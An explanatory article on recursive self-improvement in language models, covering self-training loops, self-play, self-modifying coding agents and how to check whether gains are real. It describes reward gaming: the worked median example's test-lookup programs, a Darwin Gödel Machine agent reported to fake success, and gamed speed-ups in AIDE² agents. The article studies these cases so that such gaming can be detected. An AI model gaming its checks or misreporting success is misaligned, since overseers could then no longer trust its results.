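# Recursive self-improvement in language models and how to verify that the gains are real

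## What is recursive self-improvement in a language model, and what is reward gaming?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which the improvements an AI system keeps help it make further improvements. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can do this by training on text it wrote, learning from its own grading of its answers, or rewriting the software through which it works. Every such process needs a score to decide which changes to keep. Reward gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising that score without achieving what its designers meant it to measure. Recursive self-improvement is vulnerable to reward gaming because each round builds on changes that raised the score, whether or not they made the system more capable.

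### Weights, training and rewards

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible word, or fragment of a word, is to come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and calculating again. The calculation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers (many billions of them in a large model) that normally stay the same while people use it. Training means changing the weights. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage but follows instructions poorly.

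Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. It adjusts the weights in small steps to make the example answers more probable, so a model fine-tuned on worked algebra becomes more likely to write worked algebra. In a self-training loop, the model itself generates the examples, or the feedback on them, and then trains on the result, round after round.

Reinforcement learning can train a model without worked examples. The model attempts a task, usually many times, and each attempt receives a numerical reward. Training then changes the model's weights to make highly rewarded attempts more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the form of reinforcement learning behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. This form uses problems whose answers a computer can check,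 and when the model reaches a right answer, the next stage of training encourages more text like the text that led to it. Because only the reward determines what training encourages, it encourages two programs equally if they earn equal rewards, even if one solves the problem and the other only appears to.

Rewards come mainly from verifiers and model judges. A verifier is a check that follows fixed rules, such as a proof checker or a comparison with a known answer. A model judge is a language model or other learned scorer that grades outputs, with no guarantee that it is right. One common model judge is the reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes verifiers from judges by whether their verdicts come with a guarantee. The most harmful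 mistake a judge can make in a training loop is to accept a wrong answer, because the loop then trains on it. A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts as correct. Software tests don't fit neatly into either category. Their rules are fixed, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong, because a handful of tests cannot cover every input.

To let a model work on long tasks, developers surround it with a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and code that turn the model into an agent. An agent takes an action, observes the result and continues until it reaches a stopping point. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) treats an agent as a model plus a harness, working in an environment of tasks. Because the harness is text and code, an agent that can write code can edit its own harness without changing the model's weights.

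### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). Salvaggio credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term recursive self-improvement. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007 defined it as self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, not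 only its performance at tasks. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the idea a mathematical form by describing a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful. The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, whose formulas of 1931 refer to themselves, much as Schmidhuber's program reasons about its own code.

### Changing an answer, a system or an improver

People use "self-improvement" for processes that differ a great deal in what they leave behind. Liu and colleagues put all of them into one formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

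Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Φₖ)

Here k counts the rounds, X is what changes, Φ is the feedback on X, and I is the improver, which uses the feedback to turn the current version of X into the next one. The differences are in what X stands for.

Self-improvement may refer to improving a single answer. A model drafts an essay or a program, criticises the draft and revises it. The answer may get better, although Chen, Wang and Qu report that models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Either way, the weights and the harness do not change, so the next task starts from the same point, even if the revised answer is saved to a file.

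X may instead stand for the system: its weights, prompts, memory, tools or code. Changes to the system, such as fine-tuning on solved problems or adding a debugging tool to the harness, last and affect later tasks. Promotion is the decision to keep a proposed change and build the next round on it. A system can go through many promotions and get much better at its tasks while the procedure that produces the changes stays as its designers wrote it. Chen, Wang and Qu use the term "scientific amnesia" for a case from industrial practice in which repeated training campaigns preserved the behaviour that a model had learned but built up no knowledge of how to run the next campaign.

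Finally, X may be the improver. Suppose an agent follows written instructions for finding faults in its own code, and it rewrites those instructions. If the new instructions lead to better repairs in later rounds, then one improvement has made further improvements easier, which meets Yudkowsky's definition. Liu and colleagues count the machinery that evaluates and selects changes as part of the improver, whereas Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, use the word only for the procedure that proposes changes. The narrower sense is more useful for questions about gaming because it separates proposing changes from judging them.

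The boundary between system and improver can blur when the same model does the work and proposes the changes. Better weights may help with both tasks or only one. A string of ever stronger systems does not show that the improver got better, because a fixed improver may have reached a system that was easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore ask for a swap test, which gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget and compares what they produce.

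How much recursive self-improvement exists today depends on the definition. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched papers posted up to 17 October 2026 and found 90 experimental studies that apply the term to their own systems. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic used the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote that this had not yet happened and was not inevitable.

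### Fixed and changing criteria

Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system can also change the criteria for improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey fall under the bounded kind. This distinction is independent of the one between system and improver, since an agent can rewrite its improver while the test it must pass stays the same.

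Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that when a loop modifies its own judge, scores from different rounds no longer share a scale, and they can rise solely because the criterion changed. Similarly, a student who rewrites the marking scheme between two exams cannot compare the two marks.

Keeping the criterion fixed removes this problem but leaves others. A fixed test has the same gaps in every round, so a loop has many chances to find them. Chen, Wang and Qu even write that any fixed benchmark is eventually gamed. They add that a criterion can be sound when someone chooses it and later stop being the one worth pursuing, which scores on that criterion will not show.

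For this reason researchers separate the development signal, which is the score a loop uses to decide what to keep, from an audit, which is a measurement of the claimed gain that played no part in those decisions. Audits usually rely on held-out tasks, which nobody used to train, select or tune the system. If developers save twenty versions of a model and publish the one that does best on a certain test, that test is no longer held out, even if no version was trained on it.

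### How a loop learns a trick

A hypothetical coding model learns by reinforcement. Its developers give it 100 small programming tasks, each with three visible tests. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise. One task is to write a function that finds the median of a list, which is the middle number when the numbers are in order. The tests check that the function returns 2 for [3, 1, 2], 7 for [9, 4, 7], and 6 for [5, 8, 6].

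A sound program sorts the list and returns the middle number. A lookup program checks whether the list is one of the three in the tests and, if so, returns the expected output. Both earn a reward of 1. Given the list 2, 9, 4, the sound program returns 4, but the lookup program has nothing to return because that list isn't in the tests.

In round one, the model writes a program for each task. Forty are sound, five are lookup programs and the other 55 fail, so the score is 45. Training then makes the model more likely to write all 45 rewarded programs, including the five lookups.

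The model therefore starts round two already slightly more likely to use the trick. The trick also spreads more easily than the skill, because copying out the expected outputs works on every task that shows its tests, while knowing how to find a median helps little with converting dates. The model again writes 40 sound programs, but it also writes lookup programs for 32 of the tasks it cannot solve, and the score rises to 72. A loop that keeps new weights whenever the score rises will keep the weights that produced this result. This is a false promotion, a change that the loop keeps although it brings no real gain. Lookup programs now make up 44 percent of the rewarded examples, up from 11 percent, and round three starts from there. Running the programs on fresh inputs would have shown 40 sound ones in both rounds.

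The model in this example needs no motive to game the reward, although the word "gaming" suggests one. A few of its first attempts were lookup programs, and the reward gave them the same score as sound programs. If the same model also proposes changes to its harness, reward gaming can damage the improver as well. For example, placing the tests more prominently in the prompt would make lookup programs easier to write and raise the score, so the loop would keep that change too.

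Chen, Zhu and Zheng express the general problem as r = u + e, where r is the score that the loop works with, u is the true quality of the system and e is the error. A loop that selects for a high r selects for high quality and for flattering errors at once. The errors have several sources:

- Luck in selection: among many changes with noisy scores, the highest scorer is often one that had a good day.
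- A judge's systematic mistakes: a model judge that favours long answers gives higher marks as answers get longer.
- A flawed test: the test leaves out cases that matter, as in the median example, and wrong work passes.
- Interference with the scoring: the system alters the tests, the grader or the recorded result instead of doing the task.

Luck is the easiest of these to detect, because a lucky change tends to lose its advantage on held-out tasks. A judge's bias can carry over fully to new tasks if the same judge, or another with the same bias, scores them.

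## How does a language model train itself?

In a self-training loop, something has to sort the model's output before the model trains on it. The main loops differ in what sorts the output and in how much they take from outside the model.

### Learning from answers that come out right

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), built what they believed was the first loop in which a pretrained language model improved itself by generating text. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and sets of questions with known answers. One set held 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense. The model saw ten examples of written-out reasoning, and each round then went as follows:

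1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The loop keeps the reasoning that ended in the known answer and discards the rest.
3. Where the model failed, the loop shows it the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there. If the new attempt arrives at that answer, the loop deletes the hint and keeps the reasoning.
4. Fine-tuning on everything kept produces the model for the next round. It starts from the original weights each time, which limits overfitting.

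The final model answered 72.5 percent of the common-sense test questions correctly, 12.5 points more than the same model fine-tuned to give answers directly and about the same as a model thirty times larger.

Without the hints, a question that the model cannot solve produces no training example, and the model stops improving once it solves no new questions. The filter checks only the answer, so with five options a blind guess passes one time in five, and the model then trains on whatever reasoning came with the guess. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, describes how this training also worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

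### The reward objective and one worked update

STaR approximates reinforcement learning, whose general aim Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write in this form:

J(θ) = E[R(q, a)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, q for a question from the training set, a for an answer that the model samples, and R for the reward. E means the average over questions and answers. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, J is the share of answers that are right. Training raises J by small steps in the direction

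∇J = E[A × ∇ log π(a | q)]

The term π(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, and ∇ log π(a | q) is the change in the weights that would make this answer more likely. The advantage, A, sets the size and sign of this change. It is positive for answers that did better than expected and negative for those that did worse.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, estimates the advantage by comparing several answers to the same question:

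Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers one question eight times and two answers are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

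If only one of the eight answers had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so GRPO reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, no answer's score differs from the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why self-training loops select questions that the model solves some of the time.

GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model. Clipping removes the incentive to change the probability of a piece of text by more than a set fraction, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. Neither limit depends on whether the rewards are right. If one of the two "correct" answers is a lookup program like those in the median example, it also gets +1.73.

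### Learning from preferred answers

Many tasks, such as drafting a letter, have no known answer to check a response against, so Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model grade its own responses. They first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four responses to each prompt and graded every response three times on a five-point scale. The researchers paired the responses with the highest and lowest average grades, then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

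With GPT-4 as the judge, the first model won 9.94 percent of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, and the next two won 15.38 and 20.44 percent. The model also became slightly better at grading, which later rounds would rely on. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs rose from 78.7 to 81.7 percent, although the later rounds added no new grading examples.

The gain is harder to interpret because average response length more than doubled over the same rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the win rate. However, in a small blind comparison, the researchers' own ratings agreed with GPT-4's. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, so *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had the model judge individual steps of reasoning instead of whole responses.

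SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, needs no grades. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, took 50,000 prompts from an existing dataset that also supplied a target response to each. In every round, the previous version of the model answers the prompts, and the new version learns to prefer the target to its predecessor's answer. Training increases this margin:

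λ log [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] − λ log [p_new(y′) / p_old(y′)]

The target response is y, the old model's response is y′, and the constant λ controls the size of the change. The margin grows when the new model gives y a higher probability than the old model did and gives y′ a lower one.

The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and later rounds added less and less. Chen, Deng and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the process settles only when the model's responses follow the same distribution as the targets, so the dataset limits how much the model can improve. They describe the targets as human data, but the dataset consists of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models, so some of the "self-play" gain may have come from imitating those models.

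### Self-play without human tasks

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model trains without a dataset by playing two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the true output. As solver, it must work out the output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits a set of examples. A program enters the loop only if it runs without error, uses no packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output when run twice.

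The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds. It is 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and 1 − s otherwise. For a task solved in one attempt out of eight, the proposer's reward is 0.875. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

After training, a coding model with seven billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics tests. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points and its coding score by only 5.0, although every training task was about code. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at three billion weights to 13.2 at fourteen billion. A Llama model with eight billion weights gained only 3.2 points.

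*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the Python check too. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that match the label, minus a penalty for near-repeats. The reward is therefore highest when half the answers match the label. The loop keeps questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match, and uses GRPO to train the Solver to give the label as its answer.

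Nothing in this loop checks whether the majority is right. According to VentureBeat, 79 percent of the labels were correct in the first round, and the share fell as the questions grew harder.

The average mathematics score of a Qwen model with four billion weights rose from 42.58 to 48.06, 48.44 and 49.07 over three rounds, then fell to 46.52 in the fourth. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round.

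One comparison in *R-Zero* resembles a swap test, because it changes the Challenger, which writes the questions, and keeps the same starting Solver. According to the project page, the four-billion-weight Solver scored 44.36 with questions from an untrained Challenger and 48.06 with questions from a trained one. Training the Challenger took extra computation, so the budgets were not equal, but the result suggests that the Challenger, which is part of the improver, improved.

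Self-play also makes the training score hard to interpret. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero, the Solver's reward drops sharply whenever it gets a new batch of harder questions. The reward can therefore fall even as the Solver improves, and only tests that stay the same between rounds can show whether it has improved.

| Loop | What the model generates | What sorts it | What training updates | What comes from outside |
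|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Reasoning and answers | A match with the known answer | The original model, afresh each round | Questions, answers and ten worked examples |
| Self-Rewarding | Responses and grades | The model's own grades | The current model | Human responses and rankings; prompts from another model |
| SPIN | Responses | A rule that the target always wins | The current model | Prompts and target responses |
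| Absolute Zero | Programs, inputs and answers | Python | One model in both roles | Python, the validity rules and one trivial program |
| R-Zero | Questions and answers | Agreement among ten answers | Challenger and Solver in turn | The reward formulas and filtering rules |

"Zero data" describes only the loop. Every one of these models had already learned from a vast body of text before the loop began.

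### Where can the gain come from?

A model that learned to reproduce its own output perfectly would not change. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) adds a limit from information theory called the data-processing inequality. Processing data cannot add information about the outside world to it. A gain must therefore come from a source outside the model, such as the Python interpreter, or from better use of what the model already holds.

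A model can make better use of what it already knows because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this difference as the generation-verification gap, which is how much the average quality of a model's answers rises when the model reweights them by its own checks. If 30 percent of all its answers are right, but 45 percent of the answers it approves are right, the gap is 15 percentage points, and the model can learn from training on the approved answers. If it approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero.

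Song, Zhang and colleagues found that one measure of the gap between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them grew with the computation spent on pretraining. There was little or no gap on factual questions, since checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. After a few rounds of self-training, the gap disappeared and the model's answers became less varied.

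Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call the underlying process sharpening. A model may give a good answer 40 percent of the time and spread the rest of its probability over many worse ones. Someone could find the good answer by sampling repeatedly and picking the one the model rates highest. Training can build that choice into the weights, so that the model gives the good answer on, say, 95 percent of first attempts. This makes the model more reliable without teaching it new facts. Their theory also shows that simple selection fails when the model almost never produces the good answer.

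Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extended this analysis to repeated rounds. Their reward for a response y to a prompt x is log π(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that the model itself assigns to it. They measure the starting model by

κ = E[1 / π(y* | x)]

where y* is the model's likeliest response. If that response always has probability 0.5, κ is 2, and if it has probability 0.01, κ is 100. For the hardest problems, the failure rate after one round is at least of the order of √(κ log|Π| / n), where n is the number of training examples and |Π| the number of models that training could choose between. An unsure model therefore needs a great many examples to improve in a single round. Over repeated rounds, the influence of the starting model fades exponentially, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

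In the single-round result, a model "fails" if it gives its own most likely response a probability of one half or less. This definition does not depend on correctness, so a model that becomes certain of a wrong answer counts as a success. The multi-round guarantee also assumes that the model's confidence never falls below some minimum and that its top answer stays ahead of the runner-up. The mathematics explains why self-rewarding can settle down instead of drifting, but it does not guarantee that the model settles on correct answers. It also does not cover the written five-point grades that Yuan and colleagues used.

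Results so far fit the view that the quality of the check limits how much a model improves. In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal is more reliable, ranging from formal verifiers, the most reliable, to a model's assessment of itself, the least.

### Does training add ability or bring it out?

If these loops only make a model more reliable at what it can already do, the gains should eventually stop. Researchers test this by comparing how many problems a model solves in one attempt with how many it solves when given many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100.

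In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with verifiable rewards to the original models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but given enough attempts, often tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded that training had made existing lines of reasoning more likely but had lost some others.

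Critics questioned both the measure and the training. Over hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted only attempts in which the reasoning was also correct, and the trained model kept its lead over the original. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. It solved some problems that the original had failed at every attempt.

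STaR's arithmetic experiment shows how small the difference can be between gaining a new ability and making an existing one more reliable. At the start, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time and almost never managed longer ones. After 16 rounds, its accuracy over sums of one to five digits was 89.5 percent. For practical purposes, the model had learned to add. But even a success rate just under 1 percent produces dozens of correct examples in 10,000 attempts, and the hints supplied more. In a loop that runs for many rounds, making a rare success reliable can matter as much as gaining a new ability, because the next round can build on it.

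In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were correct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rewarding wrong answers raised its score by 24.1 points and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. The same spurious rewards often did not improve Llama models or OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

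Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement had to come from the model and the training method. Shao, Li and colleagues traced it to reasoning written as computer code. Before training, this Qwen model reasoned in code in about 65 percent of its answers, and those answers were more likely to be correct. Training raised the share above 90 percent. The researchers attributed the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which can favour text the model is already likely to produce. The gain disappeared when they removed the clipping.

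*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers memorization as another explanation. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest word for word for more than half the problems, which suggests that the test was in its pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

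These findings matter for self-play because much of the evidence for it comes from Qwen models. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, R-Zero raised the mathematics scores of the two larger Qwen models by 5.1 and 7.4 points, but those of two models descended from Llama by only 2.1 and 2.7. The Qwen gains may still be real, but a rising score on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, unless a run with random rewards fails to produce the same rise. Most of these experiments used small open models, so they do not show what far larger training runs can add.

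### Why the filter matters

A training loop with no filter tends to lose rare kinds of output. Suppose a model produces a certain kind of sentence once in 1,000 times, and its successor trains on 1,000 of its sentences. The sample has a 37 percent chance of containing no sentence of that kind, which would leave the successor with no example to learn from. Over many rounds, such losses accumulate and errors compound. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) demonstrated this decline, known as model collapse, in language models and simpler systems.

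Replacing old data with synthetic text every round carries a much higher risk of collapse than adding synthetic text to a store that still contains the originals. Zenil and colleagues describe a simple case where a share α of each round's data comes from a fixed outside source. Each round then multiplies the model's distance from that source by 1 − α. With 10 percent outside data, about 12 percent of the original distance remains after 20 rounds. Even a steadily shrinking share can bring the distance toward zero, provided that the sum of the shares grows without limit.

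Filtering a model's outputs before retraining on them can improve the model as well as prevent decay. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved, for an idealised generative model, that repeatedly retraining on outputs selected for high reward drives the average reward to its maximum. The outputs lose their variety unless the loop keeps mixing in real data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, showed in a simple classification problem that the filter can be imperfect, as long as it is good enough at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

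A model can improve by training on its own filtered answers even when the filter makes mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a model answers a question correctly 25 percent of the time, and the filter accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. Each round trains the model to produce right and wrong answers in the same proportions as the accepted set. The odds of a right answer triple every round, so accuracy rises from 25 percent to 50, 75 and then 90 percent.

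Now suppose 1 percent of the original answers use a trick that the filter always accepts. Accuracy still rises at first, to about 93 percent in the sixth round. But the ratio of trick answers to right answers grows in every round, because the filter accepts every trick answer and rejects a tenth of the right ones. By round 31, most of the model's answers use the trick. The proofs about filtering apply to the reward used for selection, so they guarantee true quality only to the extent that the reward measures it.

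Loops that write their own tasks also need a filter on those tasks. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the task filter and the reward separately in a self-play loop where the solver predicts what a Python program will print. The filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter on, accuracy rose from about 14 percent to between 67 and 71 percent. It reached 67 percent even when the solver was rewarded for agreeing with its own other answers, without reference to the true output. With the filter off, accuracy fell below 1 percent in every version, including one that rewarded only matches with the true output.

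The collapses had different causes. A solver rewarded for agreeing with itself learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. A solver rewarded for the true output failed because the pool filled with programs whose output varied from run to run, so it had nothing stable to learn. In a specially built language where every program has one definite output, the solver rewarded for the true output no longer failed this way, but the one rewarded for agreeing with itself still collapsed. Having the proposer check its tasks against true outputs made a solver rewarded for self-agreement collapse faster.

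When Pu and colleagues then let 5 percent of the rejected tasks through, the gap between the solver's reward for agreement and its real accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind collapsed only when they let 40 percent through, and even then the average over several kinds of problem stayed near its starting level.

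## Do agents that rewrite their own programs become better at improving themselves?

Some loops change only the model's harness, not its weights. These changes take effect immediately and are possible even with models that outsiders can use but not retrain. Because editing a harness is programming, an agent that gets better at programming might also get better at editing itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

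For a system built around a language model, the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires are out of reach: whether an extra tool helps a coding agent depends on the model and the task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a fixed model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It stores agents in an archive, and each iteration works as follows:

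1. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance of being picked and a large number of working offspring lowers it, but the chance never falls to zero.
2. The parent's model reads the logs of its benchmark runs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
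4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. Agents that do well enough go on to larger sets.
5. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last rule keeps some agents that look like failures, because later agents may be able to build on a change that hurts performance at first. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

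After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real Python projects, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. Those figures come from tasks used in the search. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark is more trustworthy because most of its tasks played no part in choosing the agent.

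Much of the main gain survived changes of model and task, although one agent in a side experiment faked its success. The final SWE-bench agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the same harness, it solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 19.0 percent in the original harness. The same agent scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, without having seen that benchmark during the search. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved on SWE-bench by only 4.5 points. Useful changes included editing a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, and making several attempts and choosing the best.

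These results show that the agents became better at coding. The claim that they also became better at improving themselves rests on Zhang and colleagues' stated assumption that a higher coding score should mean more skill at self-modification, since self-modification is a coding task. Later work gives reason to doubt that this assumption reliably holds. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform. This would be unnecessary if an agent's own score predicted their performance, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the two can diverge.

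### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

Researchers wrote the procedure that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to turn benchmark logs into a proposed improvement, and its agents cannot edit that procedure. Also, getting better at a task does not help an agent edit its own code unless the task involves programming, so an agent that learns to write better poems does not become better at improving itself.

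*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that proposes and makes changes. The meta agent is the improver, and it can edit any part of the program, including itself. The system keeps the archive, and in the main experiments the hyperagent cannot change the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents.

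In one set of runs, hyperagents worked on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 iterations, the median test score over five runs had risen from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 on robotics. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of 0.0 on both. When the researchers rewrote its improvement procedure by hand for each task, it scored 0.590 and 0.348. The hyperagents roughly matched this version, and the differences were not statistically significant.

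The starting score of 0.0 exaggerates the gain on paper review. The first agent failed because its answers were not in the required format, so part of the improvement was learning to use that format.

The meta agents added record-keeping features to themselves. One feature recorded scores across generations and calculated whether they were rising. Another stored written conclusions. For example, an agent noted that generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but rejected too many papers, and that its critical reasoning should be combined with generation 64's better balance. These features could plausibly help an agent improve itself, but their presence does not show that they do.

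### A long run of gains with a fixed improver

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a long series of gains from an improver that does not itself change. Its system, AIDE², has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a score, such as a machine-learning model's accuracy, until it has spent a set amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The research agent sees only public scores, but the outer loop grades it on separate data and keeps a rewrite only if the rewritten agent beats the best grade so far.

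In an eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company Weco AI had developed by hand over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the hand-built one on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

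The last agent also gamed its reward less often than the first. On tasks where the agents had to write faster code for graphics chips, Srikanth and colleagues checked whether a speed-up measured in isolation survived when they used the code to train a model. They counted 21 of the first agent's 38 cases as gaming (55 percent), compared with 12 of the last agent's 38 (32 percent). They did not identify which rewrites caused the fall.

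Throughout the main run, Weco's hand-built agent rewrote the research agent. The research agent improved seven times, but the agent rewriting it did not change. The scores could have risen in the same way if the newest research agent had taken over the rewriting after each success.

### Why one run cannot isolate the improver

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng turn this difficulty into a formal argument. Let g(s, I) be the average true gain when improver I works on a system in state s with a fixed budget. A later improver is better at state s if

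g(s, I_late) > g(s, I_early)

This comparison uses the same s on both sides. A loop that changes its improver along with the rest of the system does not provide this comparison, because the early improver works on the early system and the later improver works on the later one.

Their example has two states, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If a run happens to use its early improver at A and its later one at B, the later improver appears to be better by 0.7, although the two are equally skilled. A second explanation, in which only the improver matters, would produce the same observations:

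| State and improver | Does the run show it? | Gain if only the state matters | Gain if only the improver matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A, later | No | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B, early | No | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B, later | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The explanations disagree only about the two combinations that never occur. Comparing systems with equal scores does not solve the problem, since A and B have the same score. The hyperagent experiments show how this can happen. An agent that scores zero because of a formatting fault may be one edit away from a good result, while another agent that scores zero may be unable to do the task.

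Slowing progress, on the other hand, does not show that the improver has stagnated. As a system approaches the highest possible score, its gains shrink even if its improver is getting better.

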